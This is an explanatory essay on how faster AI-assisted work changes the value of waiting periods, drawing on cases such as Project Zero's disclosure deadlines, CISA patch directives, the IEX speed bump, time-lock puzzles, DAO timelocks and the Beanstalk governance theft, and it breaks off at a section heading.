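Suppose a city holds a 60-day public consultation on a new road, and its staff can spend a combined 30 hours a day on the comments, or 1,800 hours in all. That allows three hours for each of 600 comments, but only 18 minutes each if residents start writing with AI and send 6,000. The consultation still lasts 60 days, but staff no longer have time to check the traffic figures in a long comment or visit the junction it describes.

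Staff don't have to divide their time evenly. If 5,400 of the comments make standard points and take five minutes each, they take 450 hours in total. That leaves two and a quarter hours for each of the other 600, which is not much less than before. This works only if staff can quickly tell which comments are standard, which is harder if AI has worded the same point in 5,400 different ways.

The same 60 days can also allow more thorough checking. If only 600 comments arrive and new tools let staff do five times as much in an hour, each comment gets as much checking as 15 hours of work used to provide. The city could instead do the old amount of checking in 12 days. But a 12-day consultation would be too short for a resident who is away for a fortnight, or for a neighbourhood association that meets once a month. AI has made the reading faster, but people still need as long as before to hear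 about the road and organise against it.

### Thirty days after a patch

In software security, one waiting period has recently lost most of its value, though it is no shorter. Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can use to break into a system. It reports each one privately to the software's vendor and publishes the details later. The vendor fixes the flaw with a patch, which users then have to install.

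In 2020, Project Zero published details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, even if the vendor had patched it much earlier. The team hoped that vendors would release patches early to give users more time to install them. Willis (2021), writing for the team, reported no significant change in how fast vendors worked. Vendors also worried that details would appear before most users had updated. Project Zero therefore decided that if a vendor released a patch within 90 days, it would wait another 30 days before publishing.

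Willis expected to shorten both periods gradually, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but the "90+30" rule was still in force in July 2025. That month, Willis (2025) described a further delay, the "upstream patch gap", which occurs when a vendor has a fix ready but companies that build its software into their own products have not yet passed it on.

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models have made it much faster to work out a vulnerability from its patch. The team now considers it a reasonable, though imperfect, assumption that attackers can exploit a vulnerability with no delay after its patch is released.

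To attack users who haven't updated, someone can compare the patched program with the old one, find what changed, work out what mistake the change corrects, and write code to exploit it. This is called reverse engineering, and it used to take skilled people a good deal of time. Project Zero's 30-day wait applied only to Project Zero. Attackers could get the patch on the day it came out, and only the work of understanding it held them back. The wait's value therefore depended on how much effort reverse engineering took, even though the wait was set in days.

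As a made-up example, suppose users install a patch at an even rate over 30 days. If attackers need 15 days to reverse engineer it, half the users are safe when the attacks begin. If they need three days, a tenth are safe, and if they need almost no time, hardly anyone is. Project Zero waits the same 30 days before publishing in all three cases.

Other waiting periods may also depend on effort. A wait that protects a secret is weak if the other side already has enough material to work the secret out. Suppose an archive releases files with the names blacked out and promises the names in ten years. Readers with AI might work out many of the names by comparing the files with newspapers and public registers. The five-year closure of American presidential records does not depend on effort in this way, because even a historian with unlimited labour cannot read papers that the archive has not released.

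### A fixed date for everyone

Project Zero now publishes vulnerabilities a fixed 90 days after reporting them. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* includes plans to cut this period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

| Vendor releases the patch | Details under 90+30 | Details now | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
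| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

For now, a vendor that patches on day 47 gets 43 days of silence after the patch, up from 30. Only vendors that take more than 60 days to patch get less than before. The current rule is close to the one from 2020, which did little to speed vendors up, so any improvement will probably have to come from the shorter periods that follow.

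The waiting period before publication also relies partly on flaws taking effort to find, because it keeps a flaw secret only until somebody else finds it. Silvanovich writes that AI has made it more likely that several parties, including malicious ones, will find the same bug. Secrecy is therefore less useful than it was, but the team thinks it still has some value in the short term.

That is one reason for shortening the period in stages. Vendors had told Project Zero that an immediate cut would give attackers the details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their procedures. They also warned that a very short deadline could make vendors put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones from elsewhere, and that vendors with no hope of meeting it might stop trying.

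The new policy also removes most of the steps that needed a vendor's agreement. Under the old policy, the team and the vendor had to agree on whether a bug was really fixed, often after several exchanges, and on whether the vendor qualified for a 14-day grace period. Silvanovich says these negotiations were "quickly becoming unmanageable" because the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. If "several" and "a few" both mean about three, that is a fifty-fold increase. A fixed date needs no negotiation, so both sides can automate their part.

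In this case, the step that needed another party's agreement was dropped before the deadline was, because reaching each agreement took work that a fixed date doesn't require. Vendors had never held a full veto, however, since Project Zero could publish without their consent once the deadline passed. One drawback of a fixed date is that a vendor one day from finishing a patch gets the same treatment as one that has ignored the report. Project Zero can make an exception where publication would probably cause harm on a very large scale, but it has done so only five times in 12 years. If attackers are already using a flaw, it publishes after seven days.

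### Three days for the most dangerous flaws

The time between a patch and an attack also matters to the organisations that have to install the patch. On 10 June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix vulnerabilities. Announcing it, CISA (2026) said AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch appears. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), the previous directive generally allowed 14 days to fix flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and six months for older ones.

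The deadline now depends on whether outsiders can reach the machine over a public network, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives them partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the result for all 16 combinations, which can be condensed into a smaller table.

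| Machine and attack | Not on the list, partial control | Not on the list, total control | On the list, partial control | On the list, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Exposed, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
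| Exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |

An agency can change its own deadline by taking a system off the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. For a flaw that is not on the list but allows automated attacks and total control, disconnecting the machine extends the deadline from three days to 60.

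The directive speeds up a small part of the work and postpones much of the rest. At one large agency, CISA found that 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The city can similarly spend five minutes on the standard comments to save hours for the others.

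Project Zero refuses to sort flaws by severity when deciding how long to keep them secret, because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find them. CISA sorts flaws partly by severity when deciding which ones should be repaired first, because severity affects how much an agency could lose. The two positions are compatible because they concern different decisions.

### Can organisations patch that fast?

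Organisations were already taking longer to fix known flaws before the directive. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations. According to CyberScoop, they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. AI is probably not the main reason, since Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. The figures are better evidence of how much work organisations could handle before that surge.

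*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion repair records contributed by the security company Qualys. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days. This is shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while a full fix has to cover all of them. Yet the share of cases still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, while the number of cases grew by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million.

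These figures imply that organisations had closed about 216 million cases by day 28 in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025. They closed nearly 60% more cases but still fell behind. Abbasi quotes Verizon's suggestion that there may be a "speed of light" for repairs that depend on human triage and approval. The longer record gives some reason to doubt this. Four years earlier, 31 million of 68.7 million cases (45%) were still open at day 28, so even after the recent setback organisations were closing a larger share than they used to. Their capacity has grown a great deal, though the load grew faster in 2025.

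A three-day deadline is still far shorter than either median. CISA's Chris Butera told reporters that CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours because agencies can meet the longer deadline, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, wrote on LinkedIn that three-day deadlines would be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep up.

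Extra agency staff cannot help if the vendor has not written a patch. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the directive's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and objects that they assume a patch or other remedy already exists. Cybersecurity Dive notes that vendors sometimes need more than three days for a patch, so an agency might have to disconnect a critical system.

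The check for intruders takes up much of the three days. Under the guidance Inside Privacy summarises, an agency has two hours after CISA lists a flaw to decide whether it needs the check. Staff then collect evidence before patching, because shutting down a machine can erase traces of an attack. They analyse the evidence on the second day and report on the third. AI could speed up the analysis, but many agencies have small security teams and some have never done this kind of work.

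Agencies have to meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how many will. CISA has already set deadlines this short in emergencies. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one for fixing flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The previous directive did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, so a deadline is poor evidence of how fast agencies work.

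### What waiting costs

A delay can do harm even when it works as intended. When Project Zero withheld the details of a flaw for 30 days, it withheld them from defenders too. Willis acknowledged in 2021 that this would make it harder for defenders to judge their risk, test whether a patch worked, find similar flaws and write software to detect attacks. If attackers can learn the details from the patch, withholding them mainly disadvantages defenders who lack the time or skill to do the same. Silvanovich adds that withholding details can put users at risk by creating a "false sense of secrecy".

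Suppose each day of waiting for the city's road costs residents $5,000 in lost time and higher building costs, or $300,000 over 60 days. Suppose also that one road plan in twenty contains a mistake that would cost $10 million, and that one of the comments always points it out. If staff have three hours per comment and never miss the mistake, the consultation saves $500,000 on average, which is $200,000 more than it costs. If they have 18 minutes and miss the mistake half the time, it saves $250,000 on average, which is $50,000 less than it costs.

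The city could try to restore the old three hours of attention for each of the 6,000 comments by extending the consultation to 600 days, which would cost residents $3 million. Hiring people to do the extra 16,200 hours of reading at $50 an hour would cost $810,000. Both options cost more than the consultation saves. Sorting the comments is much cheaper if staff can do it reliably. Cutting the consultation to 30 days would halve the cost of waiting but leave staff nine minutes per comment. If they then caught fewer than three in ten of the mistakes, the shorter consultation would still be a net loss.

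Delays also attract more opposition as the steps around them get faster, like the mandatory wait in the invented building permit example. But a delay may still do a lot of good even when it makes up most of the time the process now takes.

Something similar is happening with software repairs. Abbasi argues that no amount of extra staff, tools or procedures can close the gap, and recommends repairs that run at machine speed without waiting for people. The steps that delay repairs include approvals and "change windows", the set times when staff may alter a live system. These steps exist partly because a bad patch can bring down a service that people depend on. The Qualys data measure how long flaws stay open but not how many bad patches those steps caught, so they capture only the downside of waiting. Qualys also sells vulnerability management products, so it has an interest in the answer.

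According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA will review its deadlines every year to decide whether to shorten them. A review could also count the failures that hurried patches cause and lengthen a deadline where those failures outweigh the attacks it prevents.

### Which waiting periods are still worth having?

To judge whether an old waiting period still protects anyone, it helps to ask who uses the time, what they use it for, and whether their pace has changed relative to the other side's.

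| Waiting period | Who uses the time, and for what | Change in relative pace | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation on a road | Staff read comments | Slower, if AI helps writers more than readers | Sort the comments or give staff better tools |
| The same consultation | Residents hear of the plan and organise | Little change | Keep the length |
| 30 days of silence after a patch | Users install the patch | Much slower than attackers | Drop the silence and speed up installation |
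| Two weeks to cancel a purchase | A customer reconsiders | Little change | Keep the length |
| Time to test a patch before installing it | An agency checks that nothing breaks | Slower than attackers | Automate the tests, or disconnect exposed machines meanwhile |

The road consultation appears twice because a single period often serves several groups. A city that considered only its staff might give them AI tools, find that they finish in 12 days, and shorten the consultation to 12 days. Residents who had not yet heard about the road would then lose their chance to object.

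The comparison has to be with the people who could do harm during the wait, and they may not be the people the rule restrains. A developer who must wait 60 days cannot lawfully start building on day 10, however fast the firm's software is. An attacker with a software patch does not have to wait, so protection depends only on how hard the attack is and how fast the defenders work.

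## How can a delay be built that faster work cannot shorten?

Project Zero's 30-day silence lost its value because attackers learned to work faster. A delay is more reliable if its length depends on something that extra work does not change, such as the distance a signal has to travel, a fixed timetable, or a calculation whose steps must run in order. Designers of stock exchanges and blockchains have tried all three, because their users had software that acted in fractions of a second long before language models appeared.

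### Thirty-eight miles of cable

A share trades on several exchanges, and news of a price change on one takes a fraction of a second to reach the others. In that gap, the fastest traders can buy at the old price on an exchange that has not caught up, a practice called *latency arbitrage*. Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel’s Petition Against IEX Options* (2026) quotes the opening of a court opinion in which Judge Rosenbaum says latency arbitrage costs investors more than $5 billion a year.

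The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by sending it through a coil of optical fibre, originally 38 miles long, before it reaches the computer that matches buyers with sellers. Ohm and Frankle calculate that light takes just over 300 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel through those 38 miles of fibre. According to IEX's *The Speed Bump*, the coil and the rest of the route together delay orders by 350 microseconds. When IEX moved its data centre in 2024, it lengthened the coil to 44 miles to keep the total delay the same.

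The coil delays traders' orders but not the price data that IEX receives from other exchanges. Suppose a price changes elsewhere, the news takes 200 microseconds to reach IEX, and a fast trader's order would get there in 150. Without the coil, the trader would buy at the old price. The coil adds 350 microseconds, so the order arrives after 500, when IEX has already had the new price for 300. Even an order that took no time to reach the coil would arrive 150 microseconds too late, so the trader gains nothing by buying faster equipment.

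IEX could have produced the same delay more cheaply with a short program, but Ohm and Frankle give several reasons to prefer the coil of cable. An order that has reached the exchange must have passed through the coil, so nobody has to check that it waited. IEX's staff cannot remove the delay from a keyboard. Outsiders can trace the cables in the machine room, or send test orders and time them. Ohm and Frankle also suggest that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, could keep such coils in a room under its own control, where companies would find them hard to bypass.

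The owner of a cable can still replace it. IEX used to delay outgoing messages by 350 microseconds too, but in 2021 it cut that delay to 37, the time a signal needs to travel between its two data centres. Building a delay into hardware makes changing it slower and easier to notice, but only a regulator or a contract can forbid the change.

When IEX applied to become a full exchange, competitors objected that any delay would make its prices stale. The SEC approved the application. The law firm Parker Poe (2016) reports that the SEC's staff guidance treats delays of under a millisecond as negligible. In 2026 the appeals court upheld the SEC's approval of a similar exchange for options, despite objections from the trading firm Citadel Securities. The clearing house OCC (2026) says the options exchange opened on 2 October and that IEX's stock exchange handles more than 4% of American share trading.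 Investors evidently accept a slower exchange, though most trading still happens elsewhere.

The evidence that the delay helps is moderately good. IEX cites research by Edwin Hu, an SEC economist, who found that market quality improved for shares that traded heavily on IEX after it became an exchange. Zhu (2022) found larger improvements for more volatile shares. But Zhu also found that a very similar delay at another exchange, NYSE American, had a very different effect, which Zhu attributes to a few differences in design. The value of a delay is therefore hard to predict from its length.

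### Trading at set moments

Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so a trader who is a microsecond ahead can take the whole profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price.

Suppose someone has offered 1,000 shares at $10.00 when news raises their value to $10.05. On an ordinary exchange, the first buyer to react makes $50. In a batch auction, the seller has until the end of the interval to withdraw the offer. If the seller is too slow, several fast buyers will probably have bid in the same batch. Arriving first earns them nothing, so they have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $10.05 and gives most of the $50 to the seller.

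A small lead in speed still matters if news arrives just before an auction, when the faster trader can react in time and the slower one can't. The share of news for which this happens is roughly

lead in speed / time between auctions.

In a market that holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, a trader who is 0.1 milliseconds faster than rivals has an advantage on one in a thousand pieces of news.

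Budish and colleagues compared a futures contract in Chicago with a fund in New York. Both track the same index of American shares, so their prices move together over a minute, but over a millisecond they hardly do. Whenever one price moved first, a fast trader could profit from the other. Between 2005 and 2011, as traders spent heavily on speed, the median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the typical profit from each barely changed. These data come from ordinary markets, so they support the diagnosis more directly than the remedy. The prediction that batch auctions would end the race comes from a theoretical model.

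Public offices create similar races whenever they serve people in order of arrival. If a town gives 50 market stalls to the first 50 applicants, anyone with software that applies within a second of opening will beat people who fill in the form by hand. If the town instead collects applications for a month and then draws lots, speed no longer helps. This is an inference from the trading model, and it deals only with speed. Someone who sends a thousand applications will have better odds in the draw unless the town limits each person to one.

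### A calculation that machines cannot share out

In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a delay that needs nobody to run it. Their *time-lock puzzle* hides a message that anyone can read, but only after a long calculation. Ohm and Frankle mention that public figures could use one to seal their papers for decades without having to trust a librarian to keep them closed.

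The solver starts with the number 2, squares it, divides by a large fixed number *n* and keeps the remainder. The solver then squares that remainder, divides by *n* again, and repeats this *t* times. The result is

2^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The puzzle-maker chooses *n* by multiplying two secret prime numbers.

With the primes 23 and 47, *n* is 1,081. Ten squarings give the following results.

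| Squarings done | Result | Squarings done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 213 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 | 1,048 |
| 3 | 256 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 676 | 9 | 64 |
| 5 | 794 | 10 | 853 |

The fourth result, for example, is the remainder when 256², or 65,536, is divided by 1,081. To lock away the number 500, the puzzle-maker adds the tenth result, 853, takes the remainder again and publishes 272. Anyone who does the ten squarings can subtract 853 from 272 and add 1,081 to recover 500.

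A second computer doesn't speed up repeated squaring, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. More computers do shorten proof of work, since a thousand machines can each try a thousandth of the possible answers.

The puzzle-maker can find the answer without all the squaring. A theorem of Leonhard Euler lets anyone who knows the two primes reduce the exponent, in this case by multiples of 22 × 46 = 1,012. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, which is 12 more than 1,012, so the answer is the remainder when 2¹², or 4,096, is divided by 1,081, which is again 853. With realistic numbers, the maker can take a moment to set a puzzle that takes others years to solve.

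Anyone who works out the primes from *n* can take the same shortcut, and many machines can share that work. Real puzzles therefore use an *n* hundreds of digits long. The delay also depends on nobody finding another shortcut. A mathematical discovery, by people or by AI, could allow a class of these puzzles to be solved early.

Faster chips shorten the wait in a time-lock puzzle, because the puzzle fixes the number of steps but not the time each one takes. In 1999 Rivest set a public puzzle at MIT that required about 80 trillion squarings, and he meant it to last about 35 years, allowing for progress in computers. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary processor for about three and a half years. A rival team using specially configured chips was close to finishing the same calculation after about two months.

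A time-lock puzzle is therefore a form of friction based on effort, although it feels like a wait. It holds up well against someone who runs a million copies of an AI system, but less well against someone whose AI designs a faster chip.

### Proving that the steps took place

Only someone who has the secret primes can quickly check the answer to a time-lock puzzle. In 2018 Dan Boneh, Joseph Bonneau, Benedikt Bünz and Ben Fisch set out the requirements for a *verifiable delay function*. It must take a set number of steps, one after another, have only one right answer, and let anyone check that answer quickly.

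Benjamin Wesolowski published a way to do this with repeated squaring. Suppose a solver announces that ten squarings give 853. The checker replies with a randomly chosen prime, say 7. Since 1,024 = 7 × 146 + 2, the solver works out 2¹⁴⁶ mod 1,081, which is 491, and sends it back. The checker then calculates

491⁷ × 2² mod 1,081 = 853.

This matches because multiplying seven copies of 2¹⁴⁶ by 2² gives 2¹⁰²⁴. The check saves no work for ten squarings, but for a billion the checker needs only a few hundred multiplications. In practice the checker's prime is far larger than 7, so a cheating solver cannot guess it and prepare a false proof in advance.

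Nobody can be allowed to know the two primes in this system, because anyone who did could compute the answer without waiting. Whoever creates *n* has to destroy the primes in a way that convinces others they are gone, or the designers have to use a different kind of arithmetic that has no secret shortcut.

A delay function can be used to keep a public draw fair. Suppose a tax office chooses which companies to audit by combining numbers that the companies submit. The last company to submit could try thousands of numbers and send one that spares it. If the office closes submissions after ten minutes and then runs the combined numbers through a delay function that takes an hour, the last company cannot learn the outcome in time unless its chip is more than six times as fast as the office's. A careful office would allow a wider margin to guard against faster chips.

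### Timelocks

Blockchain organisations use simpler delays to protect their money. A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) is a group that holds funds on a blockchain and decides by vote how to use them. Members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they own, and software carries out the result. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, put the total in DAO treasuries at more than $30 billion.

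Usually, after someone submits a proposal to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), the software waits for a set number of blocks, the batches in which a blockchain records transactions. It then takes a *snapshot* of how many tokens everyone holds, which fixes their voting power, and opens the vote. Some DAOs then hold a successful proposal in a *timelock* for a fixed time before it takes effect.

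A wait of this kind protects the treasury only if somebody uses the time to respond. In November 2023 an attacker bought voting tokens in Indexed Finance, a largely abandoned project that still held some funds, and proposed to take control of them. One of the founders urged token holders to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it. Days later a second attacker bought more tokens than the first, enough to win.

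By then the members had already started their own proposal, which would have permanently locked everyone out of the funds. It was a day ahead and would have taken effect first. The second attacker settled for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the escape partly to luck, but neither defence would have been possible if proposals had taken effect immediately.

Few people may be available to object. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) studied 54 DAOs in which holders can delegate their votes, in *Systematizing DAO Governance*. In the median DAO, the largest delegate controlled about 42% of the delegated votes. In about two-thirds of the DAOs with usable data, the largest delegate could meet the minimum turnout alone. A proposal can therefore reach its timelock after only one person has voted, which leaves everyone else to find any mistake during the wait. Madhwal and colleagues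 stress that this is not evidence of anyone seizing control.

### The theft from Beanstalk

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital coin meant to stay at one dollar, lost its funds in an attack despite having a minimum delay. An ordinary vote lasted about a week, but an emergency route allowed a proposal to take effect after 24 hours if two-thirds of the voting power supported it. Stephens's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* and Team Loan Rangers' student slides, *The Beanstalk $BEAN exploit* (2023), reconstruct the attack.

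1. On 16 April 2022 the attacker deposited enough coins to submit two proposals. One offered $250,000 to a Ukrainian relief fund. The other pointed to an address where no program yet existed, so voters had nothing to read.
2. A day later, the attacker took out a *flash loan* of about $1 billion. Such a loan needs no collateral, because the whole transaction fails unless the borrower repays within it.
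3. The attacker converted the money into assets that carried voting power and deposited them, which gave the attacker well over two-thirds of the votes.
4. The attacker used the emergency route, and the software carried out the second proposal, which handed over the project's assets.
5. The attacker repaid the loan.

The last four steps took place in a single transaction. The project's own statement, *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (Beanstalk Farms, 2022), confirms the flash loan, puts the attack at about 12:24 UTC on 17 April, and gives the loss as about $77 million in users' assets, excluding Beanstalk's own coins. Feichtinger and colleagues put the attacker's profit at about $76 million and the total damage at about $182 million. The $182 million appears to include Beanstalk's own coins, and the developers later destroyed those the attacker still held.

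The attacker obeyed the 24-hour rule, but the wait came before the vote, when there was no program to examine and the attacker held few votes. The proposal was executed immediately after the vote. A snapshot of voting power from before the loan would have stopped the attack, because the borrowed money would not have counted. A day's wait after the vote would probably have stopped it too, since the developers could have seen a single account suddenly acquire most of the votes. They paused the whole system soon after they learned of the attack, but the money was already gone.

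An earlier independent audit did not help either. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the security firm Omniscia had audited Beanstalk, but said afterwards that the code in use differed from the code it had examined. Beanstalk's developers disputed this. If Omniscia was right, its approval applied only to an earlier version of the code.

### Emergency routes

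Beanstalk kept an emergency route when it rewrote its rules. According to Goverland, two-thirds of the voting power can still approve a proposal after 24 hours, but voting power now depends on what people held when the proposal was made. A group of human keyholders must then carry out the decision, and may refuse if a flash loan has distorted the vote. The new rules therefore add independent approval to the delay.

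Another project, UMA, also makes its emergency route expensive. Anyone may propose an emergency action, but the required deposit is so large that a single person is unlikely to afford it, according to the security firm OpenZeppelin (2022). UMA's team then decides whether to execute the proposal, so it has a veto.

Approval by several people is a weaker safeguard when no delay follows it. Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) describes an attacker who rapidly took over the powers of the Security Council at Drift, a financial project, and stole about $280 million. Days earlier, according to QuillAudits, Drift had adopted a rule that let any two of the council's five members act without a timelock, an enforced wait before a decision takes effect. A two-day wait would have made the transfer of power visible before the attacker could use it. QuillAudits,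 which sells monitoring, argues that monitoring would have caught the attack, but nobody can know whether anyone would have noticed.

Emergencies sometimes require fast action, usually to stop something. Beanstalk's developers needed to be able to pause the system within minutes, but they had much less reason to let anyone move all its funds within a day. An office could likewise let one official suspend a payment immediately but require the full wait to release it. A mistaken suspension can hurt someone who needs the money for rent, so any suspension should lapse after a few days unless a second official confirms it.

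### A legal clock that restarts

American merger law has had an adjustable waiting period since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Companies that plan a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and usually wait 30 days before they complete it. The period begins only when the agencies have complete filings. If the agency in charge wants to investigate further, it can issue a *second request* for documents before the 30 days run out. The companies must then wait until 30 days after they substantially comply.

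The buyer can also withdraw its filing and resubmit it within two business days, which gives the agency another 30 days. Buyers do this when they think the extra time will spare them a second request, which can take months and cost millions of dollars to answer.

AI puts pressure on this clock because much of the total wait consists of the companies' own work. The figures below are invented.

| | Companies need 120 days to comply | Companies need 30 days to comply |
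|---|---|---|
| Complete filing | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Second request | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Companies comply | Day 150 | Day 60 |
| Earliest date for the merger | Day 180 | Day 90 |

The final 30 days are the same in both columns. But the agency used to have another 120 days to interview customers and rivals while the companies gathered documents, and it now has only 30. Agencies often negotiate agreements in which the companies promise to wait longer, and these agreements would matter more if AI made compliance this fast.

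### Rules for an office's clock

Nobody has tested a full set of such rules in a public office facing a surge of AI-written files. Merger law shows that some of the rules are workable, and the blockchain cases show what can happen when others are missing, but the rest of the argument for them is inference.

*The clock should start when the file is complete and readable.* Merger law already requires completeness. Beanstalk is a strong case for requiring readability too, since its voters spent 24 hours waiting on a program that did not exist. An office could require searchable text, a short summary and an index. Officials might stall by reporting one missing page after another, so they should have to list everything missing within a fixed time, such as ten days.

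*A rule can pause or restart the clock when the proposer adds material.* If a developer replaces the traffic study on day 55 of a 60-day consultation, residents have five days to read the new one. Restarting suits a change of substance, while a pause is enough when the office is waiting for an answer. Under European merger law, the European Commission can pause its own deadline while a company fails to supply information that the Commission has formally demanded. Only the proposer's material should have this effect, because opponents could otherwise delay a project indefinitely by sending in new documents.

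*The wait can grow with the number of pages filed.* This rule is an inference from arithmetic. If an office can read 200 pages a day, a 30-day wait gives it time to read 6,000. If the law adds a day for every further 200 pages, a 12,000-page file waits 60 days, which gives the applicant a reason to send fewer pages. Applicants could respond by making each page denser, as they do under a page limit. Files that arrive together would also still compete for the same readers.

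Publishing pending decisions can let people use the delay to oppose them. Holders in Indexed Finance could organise against the first attack because the proposal was public. That is only one case, and the holders had money at stake. A notice on a council website may attract nobody. Automatic alerts to people who live near a site or have asked to follow a subject would make better use of the time.

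*Silence can count as refusal.* Merger law does the opposite and lets a merger go ahead if the agencies do nothing, although they may still sue afterwards. In the invented example of the overloaded planning office, builders could start on unread plans because silence counted as consent. Treating silence as refusal would have blocked sound plans. It also lets a hostile office stop a project without giving a reason. No evidence from the cases above settles which rule is worse, so the choice should depend on whether the action can be undone. A city can order the removal of a shop sign that it failed to examine, but it cannot restore a demolished house. For actions like demolition, silence should mean refusal, and the applicant should be able to ask a court to order the office to decide.

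## Are separate approvals still separate when the approvers use AI?

A waiting period protects people only if somebody uses it to look for problems, and many procedures leave that job to a second approver. But if a builder uses AI to write a drainage report and the water authority uses AI to check it, both can miss the same error, so the authority's approval adds little assurance beyond the builder's own word.

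### What makes an approver independent

A rule that requires a second signature guarantees a second name. An independent judgement takes more than that.

| What the approver needs | At the water authority | How the authority can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own information | Inspectors measure the water pressure on site | Officials see only the builder's report |
| Its own method | Engineers work out the demand in their own way | Both sides run the same AI model on the same report |
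| Its own incentives | Staff gain nothing from saying yes | The budget depends on fees from approved projects |
| Its own appointment | The builder cannot choose or remove the official | The builder picks and pays the reviewer |
| Time and power to refuse | The official can read the file and stop the project | Each file gets two minutes, or a refusal has no effect |

AI mainly threatens the approver's information, method and time. Having a model read the builder's report takes far less work than visiting the site, and the same model may have written the report. How approvers are appointed and what incentives they have depend little on AI, and many institutions handled both badly long before it. An approver can also be strong in one respect and weak in another, as when a judge whom nobody can dismiss relies on a summary written by one side's software.

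### How often both reviewers miss the same problem

*False agreement* occurs when two reviewers both accept something that is wrong. Suppose one reviewer wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of bad files and the other a share *p*₂. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept as

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here ρ is the *error correlation*, which is 0 if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they make mistakes on exactly the same files. The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap expected by chance alone, and the remaining term is the extra overlap due to the correlation between their errors.

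| Each reviewer misses | Both miss if ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.56 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of bad files | 0.25% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 10% |
| 20% | 4% | 8.8% | 13.0% | 20% |

A reviewer who misses 10% of bad files lets through 100 out of 1,000. An equally good, independent second reviewer would cut that to 10. If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the second reviewer still stops 63 of the 100, but 37 get through. An office that multiplied the two error rates would expect only 10, so it would underestimate the number of missed files by almost a factor of four.

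Making reviewers more accurate reduces false agreement, as does making them more independent. Halving both error rates lowers it from 3.7% to 1.7%, while cutting the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers it only to 2.8%.

The formula averages over ordinary files, so it is too optimistic when someone is trying to cheat. If 1% of forged invoices would fool both reviewers, a forger who can privately test drafts on the same AI models needs about 100 attempts to find one. Forgers can do this if the institution uses widely available models for its checks.

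### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

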